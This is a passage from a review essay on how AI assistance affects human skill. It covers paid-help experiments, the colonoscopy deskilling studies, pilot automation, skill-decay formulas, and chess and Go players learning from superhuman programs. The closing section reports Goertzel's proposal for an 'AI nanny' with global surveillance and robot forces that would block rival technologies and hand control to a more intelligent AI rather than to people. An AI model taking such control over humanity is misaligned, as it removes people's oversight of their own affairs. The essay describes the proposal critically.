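In the reward experiment people lost points that were worth nothing, but *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested small charges in real money. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned 15 cents, and each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and took either 1.5 or 2.7 cents from the participant's bonus.

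People asked for help 6.7 times on average at the lower price and 3.3 times at the higher one. The difference is large, but individual use varied so much that it was significant only by a loose standard. In the last phase all the groups were equally accurate, but those who had received cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had paid more and 92 for those who had never had help. Cheap help therefore seems to have made people somewhat slower, and the higher price seems to have prevented this. The analysis covers 124 of the 150 people recruited.

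Wu and colleagues found that people who worked longer on each puzzle before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. They did not assign people to wait, so people who were already improving quickly may have gone longer before needing help. Scores during the assisted phase also overestimated how well people who had asked for help would do alone.

### Comparing the levers

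An intervention can reduce AI use without improving unaided skill, as the points reward did. The table gives both results for each lever.

| Lever | Effect on AI use | Effect on unaided skill |
|---|---|---|
| No answer button (chess) | Players could not ask for moves | Improved 64%, against 30% with the button |
| Messages about one's own requests | Fewer full answers | Probably better than AI alone, about equal to no AI |
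| Points reward | Less help of any kind | No gain |
| Higher price | Probably fewer requests | Same accuracy, faster than with cheap help |
| Delay (Berlin) | Ten minutes less access, then a burst of questions | No clear gain over no AI, possibly worse than immediate access |
| Supervised exams | Widespread outsourcing despite them | Not tested separately |
| Social expectation | Written advice reduced pasting | No gain in exam scores |

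The strongest evidence supports removing the answer button, but a teacher can do that only inside a particular program. The chess players could presumably have opened another engine at home, and students can open another chatbot.

The result on delay comes from the textbook experiment by Fischer and colleagues, in which students had no answers to copy. A delay might work better if it came before a finished solution. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session, but the chess trial tested neither.

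Supervised exams reward unaided skill but do not ensure that students practise. In *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, Riley (2026) reports that the Chinese pupils had closed-book exams every month, yet about half of the AI users were still outsourcing all their homework after five months, though more might have done so without exams. Holding the exam sooner may not be enough either. The Turkish pupils, who also earned marks for practice, copied answers less than 90 minutes before an exam on the same material. The lecturer whose students could open another chatbot now has each student defend their work in a one-to-one conversation. This makes it hard for students to pass off work they do not understand, but he has not measured whether they learn more.

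Social expectation is the hardest method to judge. The chess players' coaches reminded them to practise, and the app ranked them on a leaderboard, yet their use of the button doubled. Both groups had the same coaches and leaderboard, so the trial can't show whether requests would have risen faster without them. The closest thing to a test is the written advice in the Nottingham Esperanto lesson, which reduced pasting but did not raise exam scores.

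## Keeping skills that people already have

Removing the answer button can protect someone who is still learning, but most professionals who now work with AI learned their jobs before it arrived. The danger for them is deskilling, which means losing a skill through lack of use. The main evidence that AI deskills experts comes from doctors who search the bowel for early signs of cancer, and other researchers dispute it. Aviation has a longer record, because airline pilots have worked with automatic systems for decades.

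In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors search is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI software can mark anything on the screen that looks like a growth.

### Four Polish clinics before and after AI

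Four clinics in Poland introduced AI software for colonoscopy between 25 November and 14 December 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

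| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found a cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |

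The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four clinics.

The clinics belonged to a trial of AI in cancer screening. Once they had the software, the date of an examination determined whether it was on or off, so the use of AI in the later examinations was more or less random. The researchers did not randomise which doctors or clinics would get AI, and no clinic went without it. The two detection rates come from different months and different patients, so the main result is an ordinary before-and-after comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients without AI were part of the random assignment.

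A fairer comparison uses only the later months, when doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations with AI and 22.4 percent of the 648 without it. This gap could easily be due to chance, and it measures how much the software helped, not how much skill the doctors had lost.

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier. According to Budzyń and colleagues, a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials put the average benefit of such software at about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had kept their old skill and the software had given its usual benefit, they would have found adenomas in about 36 percent of examinations with AI. They may have become less watchful even with the software running, or something else may have lowered detection in every examination that winter.

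### The objections and the authors' reply

One possible explanation for the drop in detection is that the patients changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics gave the free places to people on their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations, the kind in this study. The later patients were somewhat younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found lower odds of detection after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, range 0.53 to 0.89). However, they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, and the clinics had not recorded the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. Zhou thinks the adjustment probably missed some differences between the earlier and later patients.

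In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload may instead have left the doctors hurried or tired, since the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The suspension of screening weakens this objection, because the extra diagnostic examinations partly replaced screening examinations that the study did not count. Nobody reported how many colonoscopies the doctors did in total.

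The clinics' records also lacked withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. A doctor who hurries this step will find fewer adenomas even if they are still as good at recognising them, and the researchers could not check whether this had happened.

The lack of a significant fall in the other measures is weaker evidence against a true loss of skill than Margondai and colleagues suggest. The number of adenomas found per examination fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate, but the drop narrowly missed significance because the count varies so much from patient to patient. The detection rate for advanced adenomas did not fall, but doctors found only about 50 before and 40 after. Large growths are also the easiest to see, so the missed adenomas were probably small.

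About two-thirds of the fall in detection rate came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2 to 22.4. The clinics that started with the highest rates also lost the most. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, reads this as a sign that the best performers are most at risk. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, since an unusually good three months at a clinic is usually followed by a more ordinary three. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility. It explains the differences between clinics better than it explains why all four got worse.

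Three groups of doctors and researchers wrote to the journal about the study. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors using AI may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials to find out whether the effect is real. They had already acknowledged the change in patients, the missing withdrawal times and the rise in examinations in the original paper, and their reply gave no new data on any of these.

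### Later tests in Norway and Japan

The most useful later test followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

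| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but it is consistent with a fall in their rate from about 28 to 23 percent.

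The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, over up to several years. The inexperienced ones gained experience during that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The measure also excluded the smallest growths, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. Still, the Norwegian trial included more examinations per doctor, and it does not support the idea that a period with AI leaves experts permanently worse.

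Both results could be right, because the trials tested doctors at different moments. The Norwegians had stopped using AI, while the Poles were switching between days with it and days without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. An experienced doctor might wait for the software to mark something even on a day when it is off, but go back to searching properly once it has gone for good. Such a doctor would have picked up a bad habit but would still have the skill. Troya and colleagues, whose experiment both teams cite, found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on.

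A three-year study in Japan also found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms, comparing 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI held steady among doctors who had started with low rates, and doctors with high rates maintained or improved their performance. However, doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

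Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that, in the same data, doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that such large growths would be hard to miss in either room, so the two groups of patients probably differed. If Henry and East are right, doctors could keep a high detection rate while becoming worse at finding the most dangerous growths.

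In the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", a finding that needs testing before anyone relies on it. Together, the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese results are weak evidence that experienced doctors lost skill after a few months of using AI. It is not yet known whether some of them search less carefully while they have AI. Budzyń and colleagues have proposed settling this with randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in a random order.

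### What pilots keep and what they lose

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the jobs they could not automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual because the plant is already behaving abnormally, but the operator has had little practice because the machine normally does the work. A former expert may therefore be a beginner again by the time they have to take over.

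Bainbridge also pointed out that the most reliable systems may require the most training, since they give operators the fewest chances to practise. The first operators of a new system bring skills from years of working by hand, which the people they train will not have.

She warned that physical skills deteriorate without use, which turned out to be only partly right for airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with progressively less automation. At first the autopilot flew. Then the pilots steered with the help of the *flight director*, a display that shows which way to turn. Finally they steered using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted significant errors of speed, altitude and course.

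The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They did much worse at mental tasks that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating the mental picture these tasks require is "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots who thought more about other things while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

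However, Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they could not show that the pilots had ever been better at these tasks. They also had no comparison group of similar pilots who had spent their careers with less automation. The contrast between hand skills and mental skills is clear, but it is an inference that automation caused it.

Sometimes a crew has never learned the skill it needs in an emergency. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and did not recover. French investigators noted that the crew had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings.

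American rules address parts of the problem. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This mostly exercises the hand-flying skills that Casner's pilots had kept. Since March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration has required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly slowly by hand, cope with unreliable speed readings, recover from stalls, and fly departures and arrivals on instruments without the autopilot. The last exercise comes closest to the mental work that Casner's pilots found hard.

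The FAA's 2022 circular *Flightpath Management* recommends that airlines also give pilots chances to fly by hand on ordinary flights, but the rules set no minimum number of hours for hand flying. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined 189 results from 53 studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising and took another test later. People tested within a day had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was very large, at 1.4 standard deviations.

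Mental skills faded faster than physical ones, as in the cockpit. Skill also faded faster on tasks judged by accuracy than on tasks judged by speed, and faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on ones that resemble real work. People lost less when the test conditions resembled their training. These studies mostly describe people who had recently learned a skill and then stopped practicing completely, so they probably overstate how fast a doctor with 28 years' experience would decline.

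Experts hold on to skills longer partly because of *overlearning*, which means continuing to practise after first getting something right. A trainee pilot who makes fifty more landings after the first perfect one is overlearning. In *Effect of Overlearning on Retention* (1992), James Driskell and colleagues combined earlier experiments and found a moderate benefit, which grew with the amount of extra practice but fell by half in about 19 days. Overlearning in a single stretch therefore delays the need for refreshers but doesn't remove it. A pilot's hand-flying skills come from thousands of landings over many years, which combine overlearning with spaced practice.

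### Setting a refresher interval

An organisation that wants its staff to stay competent without AI has to decide how often they should practise. The simplest way to estimate this is to assume that a skill loses the same fraction of its strength every month:

S(t) = S₀ × e^(−kt)

Here S₀ is the share of test cases someone gets right straight after training, S(t) is the share they get right after t months without practice, and k is the rate of decay. People often find a half-life easier to picture than a rate. If a skill halves in h months without practice, then k = ln 2 ÷ h, or about 0.693 ÷ h.

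Suppose that a radiologist identifies 90 percent of fractures correctly without AI after a refresher course, that the hospital will not accept less than 75 percent, and that the half-life is 12 months. These numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Then k = 0.693 ÷ 12 = 0.0578 per month. The next refresher is due when the score reaches the hospital's minimum, F:

F = S₀ × e^(−kt), so t = ln(S₀ ÷ F) ÷ k = ln(0.90 ÷ 0.75) ÷ 0.0578 = 0.1823 ÷ 0.0578 ≈ 3.2 months

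The interval depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Score after training | Lowest acceptable score | Half-life | Refresher needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 12 months | 3.2 months |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 6 months | 1.6 months |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 24 months | 6.3 months |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 12 months | 4.1 months |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 12 months | 2.0 months |

The hospital can replace the assumed half-life with a measured one by testing people twice. If radiologists score 0.90 after the course and 0.80 three months later, with no unaided practice in between, then k = ln(0.90 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 3 = 0.039, which gives a half-life of almost 18 months and an interval of 4.6 months. Everyone should take the second test before the score matters, because the schedule is meant to prevent unnoticed drops below the minimum.

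The formula predicts that the score will keep falling towards zero. It puts the radiologist at 22 percent after two years, which is hard to believe of someone with years of experience. Forgetting is usually quick at first and slower later, so a rate measured over the first few weeks overstates the loss after a year, and a rate measured over a whole year understates the early drop. A good refresher also tends to slow later forgetting, so the interval between refreshers should grow as people repeat the training.

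The skills within a job also fade at different speeds. A single score for flying would average manual control, which held up, with navigation, which did not. The hospital should calculate the interval for the fastest-fading skill that patients depend on, and for the weakest members of staff, since some people are already below 75 percent when the average reaches it.

The formula also assumes that the loss comes from lack of practice. Applied to the Polish detection rates, it would give a half-life of about nine months. But almost half of the doctors' later examinations were without AI, and doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to find adenomas that quickly while still doing it every week. If AI did cause the drop, a better explanation is that they searched less carefully, and a refresher every three months might not correct that.

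### Practising without AI at work

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Several doctors now propose the same for AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and UCSF CODEX gives similar advice, but neither tested it.

If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, doctors working without it would miss an adenoma they would otherwise have found in about one of every 12 or 13 patients. That is a lot to ask of patients for the sake of the doctor's training. Doctors would miss far fewer adenomas by turning the software off if experienced doctors gain little from it, as in Norway. Zhou reports that a three-month trial at her own hospital, Stanford, found no significant benefit either. Where AI clearly helps,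 doctors can practise on recorded examinations, or search alone first and let the AI check afterwards. Checking afterwards is easy with an X-ray but harder during a colonoscopy, because the doctor searches while withdrawing the camera.

**Rotation** means that each person works with AI on some days and without it on others. The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing it, and their results conflict. The Polish doctors alternated by date, and their unaided detection fell within months. The Japanese doctors worked in rooms with AI and in rooms without it, and their unaided detection did not decline over three years. Neither study compared rotation with daily AI use, so nobody knows whether rotation protects skill. But it leaves an organisation with people who have recently done the job alone, which matters if the AI fails.

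The evidence for drills is stronger, though it comes from outside AI. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned health workers to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58 percent of the monthly group performed it excellently, compared with 26, 21 and 15 percent of the other groups, in that order. The monthly group had only 26 people, about half as many as each of the others, so some of the less keen may have dropped out. Although resuscitation is mainly a physical skill, it still needed frequent practice, probably because most health workers rarely use it and have not overlearned it as pilots have overlearned landing.

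Drills for AI-assisted work should include the mental steps that fade fastest. A crew that only practises landings, or a radiologist who only practises marking fractures known to be there, would be practising the easy part. Better drills would have pilots work out their position after the map display fails, or give radiologists a mix of normal and abnormal images with some plausible but wrong AI suggestions. Drills should also be unannounced, since an operator who knows when one starts will already be paying attention.

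In The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk advise doctors to track their own detection rates with and without AI so that they notice changes early. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit both rates. Separating the two is sensible, but ordinary records are too noisy to show much about one doctor. A doctor would need about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in their rate from 28 to 22 percent. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in the later period.

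A hospital could find out much sooner whether its doctors are losing skill by using a standard set of recorded examinations in which experts have already marked every growth. Each doctor would search a new selection without AI a few times a year. Because the difficulty of the cases would be known, a low score would point to the doctor's searching rather than a change in the patients. The test would show whether doctors can still find adenomas when they try, but only records from ordinary days would show whether they look as carefully when they are not being tested.

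## Learning from machines that outperform every human

A hospital can test its doctors on recorded examinations because experts have already marked the growths. When a machine is better than every expert, nobody can write such an answer key, so people who want to improve have to learn from the machine. A guardian AI's pupils would be in that position, as chess and Go players have been for years. Programs overtook the best chess players in the late 1990s and the best Go players in 2016, but people still compete without help, so their games are a long record of independent skill.

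### Sparring with early chess computers

Chess computers helped people learn long before the machines could beat every human player. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, compared players in Western Europe, where chess computers went on sale in 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, where they were almost impossible to get until 1989. The data cover more than 20,000 players and over 500,000 tournament games. The two groups' ratings moved in parallel until 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989.

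Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points on the Elo scale, on which a novice has about 800 points and a world champion almost 2,900. This is a small gain, raising a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 percent to just under 52. But Gaessler and Piezunka knew who could have bought a chess computer, not who owned one, so people who trained with one probably gained more.

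Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways in the 1980s, which could also explain the gain. The best evidence that computers caused it is that it appeared only among players weaker than the strongest computer on sale at the time. Players with few local tournaments, and so few human opponents, also gained more. Western players seem to have improved more with white, the side they usually took against early computers, than with black, although this difference could be due to chance.

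Players with access to computers were worse at winning after an opponent's blunder. Computers rarely make the careless mistakes that tired people make, so players who trained with them had less practice punishing such mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a training program should sometimes blunder on purpose.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, expected to win all five games of his 2016 match against Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, but lost four. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, so professionals could not study with a superhuman program until February 2017, when the publicly available Leela adopted a similar method.

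Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied professional Go games from before and after AlphaGo in a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They measured the quality of a move by having a superhuman program estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. According to Scientific American, quality had stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after 2016–2017, though perhaps not by enough for people to beat the programs consistently.

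To test whether players had improved simply by copying openings from one another, Shin and colleagues looked at novel moves, which did not appear in earlier game records. Before AlphaGo, novel moves had contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones. Afterwards they became more common, came earlier in the game and were associated with better decisions. This makes copying from other people's games an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out copying from the program, since a professional who memorised a new opening from it would also be playing a novel move.

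Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked more closely at the years around Leela's release. They analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games, 749,190 moves in all. For each of a player's 15 moves, they calculated the chance of winning after the player's move minus the chance after the program's best move, then averaged the differences. A player who always chose the program's move would score 0, and one who lost 2 percentage points on every move would score −2.

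The average was −2.47 before Leela's release and improved by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent, afterwards. Players had been improving slightly before the release, but about 17 times as fast after it. They also chose the program's first choice more often and made fewer large errors. Professional matches ban AI assistance, so these gains are in independent skill.

Every professional could use the new programs, so Choi and colleagues had no group without access. Instead, they compared players under 27 with older ones, assuming the younger players had taken up the programs more eagerly. The younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more. This is consistent with AI causing the improvement, but young players might have been improving faster for other reasons.

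The improvement was largest early in the game. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the greater uncertainty of the opening, which leaves more to learn. Players may also have memorized moves, which helps most in the opening because those positions recur from game to game, while later ones are nearly always new. Professionals probably did some of both. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, described looking at the program's suggested moves, reviewing other positions and studying the winning chance of each move. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, also concluded that people seem to improve by observing the AI's reasoning.

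The burst of new openings did not last. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, describes the disruption as modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of recorded Go. It adds that openings had been growing less varied since the early 1980s, so AI can't be the only cause of that trend. On an online chess platform, according to *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), the variety of openings fell as players did more analysis with AI. Another change in professional Go seems to have lasted longer. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), using games from 1980 to 2026, reports that since AI arrived, professionals have sustained positions in which different parts of the board depend more strongly on one another, as the programs do.

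### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

The Go professionals had to work out for themselves what they could learn from the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers worked in six steps.

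1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other (a large gap at that level), and kept the positions in which the two disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from its search. At every step they recorded the activity of the network's artificial neurons as a list of numbers, z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for a worse one.
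3. They looked for a list of weights, v, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching neuron's activity and adding up the results. They chose the simplest list that worked, with most weights at zero, and treated it as a candidate *concept*, an idea that might explain AlphaZero's preference.
4. They tested whether each concept was teachable. The pupil was an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
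5. They checked whether each concept was new to people by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between human players. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 passed both tests.
6. They searched for positions in which the concept explained AlphaZero's choice and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

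*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four grandmasters who took part as former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without any description of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

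| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson (new puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, bringing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further along the diagonal, where it attacked a piece. If the opponent drove it away with a pawn, the bishop went back to the central square, but the pawn's advance had weakened the shelter around the opponent's king. White could later give up the queen for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster missed all four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards. Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over captured pieces, but missed it in a similar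 puzzle after the lesson.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift the average) of 0.12. With results this mixed, the standard error can hardly be below 0.3, so the gain is probably real but much less certain than the published error suggests.

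Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without a lesson. The players may just have learned to look for strange moves, although the researchers think top grandmasters do that anyway. The researchers counted a move as correct only if it was AlphaZero's, and some players mentioned that move but then chose another. Nobody retested the grandmasters later or checked whether they used the ideas in tournaments.

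### Explaining a superhuman move in words

Grandmasters can learn from sequences of moves alone, but most players would need someone to explain the idea behind them. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the continuations chess programs recommend are often too hard for most players, especially non-experts, to follow.

A language model's fluent explanation may describe nothing useful. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, gave eight models positions from 100 master games and asked why Stockfish, the strongest chess program, preferred one move to another. They then tested whether the feature a model named also separated good continuations from bad ones in positions it had not seen. One explanation was that Black had a pawn on a particular square, which was true after the good move but also in similar positions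 where the advantage was gone.

The models averaged between 3 and 17 percent on a scale where a perfect explanation scores 100 percent. Press and Golubev raised the averages to between 17 and 30 percent by having each model first build a set of general features that occurred more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the new one in 60 percent of their choices, with an uncertainty range of 49 to 71 percent. The players only judged the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would play better after reading them.

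A model can also be trained both to play and to explain its moves. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes one, built on the principle that an explanation is only as good as the move it explains.

### What games offer that other work lacks

Chess and Go players get very clear feedback. Every game ends in a result, and a program can judge each move within seconds. Anyone who doubts the program can play on from the position and see who wins. A lost training game harms nobody. Professionals also have strong reasons to practise, including the $400,000 first prize of Go's Ing Cup.

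Chess practice is worthwhile because competitions ban assistance. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players across ordinary chess tournaments, tournaments where they played together with a program, and tournaments between programs. It concluded that adopting AI made people's traditional chess abilities obsolete. A ban preserves the reason to learn but doesn't guarantee good training, as the players with an answer button found in the 12-week chess course.

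Mathematics gives even clearer feedback than chess when people write proofs in a language that lets a computer check each step. But the check doesn't show which idea makes the proof work. Reading a million-line proof at ten seconds a line would take almost 2,800 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Mathematicians could learn more from such a proof if someone extracted its main ideas and turned them into exercises, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's concepts. A fair test of what they learned would be to have them prove new theorems without AI.

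Practice is easy to arrange in medicine where hospitals keep old scans and know what later happened to the patients. A student could study an AI's diagnosis of one scan and then try a similar one alone. Feedback on treatment is much weaker, because doctors see what happened to a patient but not what would have happened with another drug. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new knowledge is easier to validate there than in medicine or science. Medicine also has nothing like the ban on computer help in chess tournaments, and a hospital with a superhuman diagnostic program would have good reason to let doctors use it on every patient. Doctors would then need separate unaided tests to give them a reason to keep learning.

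**Engineering** is closer to games when engineers can simulate a design. Someone who learns from an AI how to make a lighter bridge can design another one alone and calculate within minutes whether it would carry the load. The calculation is less reliable for faults that take decades to appear, such as corrosion in an unusual joint. Clients pay for a bridge that stands up, whoever designed it, so engineers have less reason than chess players to work without AI.

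Government lacks nearly all the conditions that help people learn from superhuman machines in games. A finance minister can't try a tax reform a thousand times, and its effects arrive years later, mixed with those of wars, elections and harvests. People also disagree about what counts as a good result. An official who followed a superhuman adviser's plan and saw the economy grow would not know whether the plan had caused the growth, let alone why it had worked.

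Officials could at least rehearse negotiations. Gaessler and Piezunka note that companies already hire consultants to play their competitors in war games, and that AI could make such partners much easier to find. An official could practise a trade negotiation against an AI fifty times in a month. This would help only as far as the AI behaved like the real negotiators, including when they were tired, proud or mistaken.

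## Whether a guardian AI could teach people to manage without it

Chess and Go professionals learn from superhuman programs, but no one's life depends on those programs. People under a guardian AI would be learning from the system that kept them safe, and they might find out how well it had taught them only after it failed. Essays and stories describe what such a guardian might be like. Besides the trials and school records, the evidence on whether it could teach comes from economic models of how AI affects learning and from organisations that preserved a skill or tried to recover one.

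### Guardians in essays and fiction

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots, including teacher robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity and preventing the development of technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

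Goertzel's nanny, however, would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI, rather than to people, within 200 years, a period he calls somewhat arbitrary. People would spend that time working out how to make the handover go well. His list of goals does not include teaching people to do the nanny's work, and one of his reasons for building it is that people will become less and less able to monitor dangerous technology. The abstract of his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a nanny that holds back more powerful AI forever.

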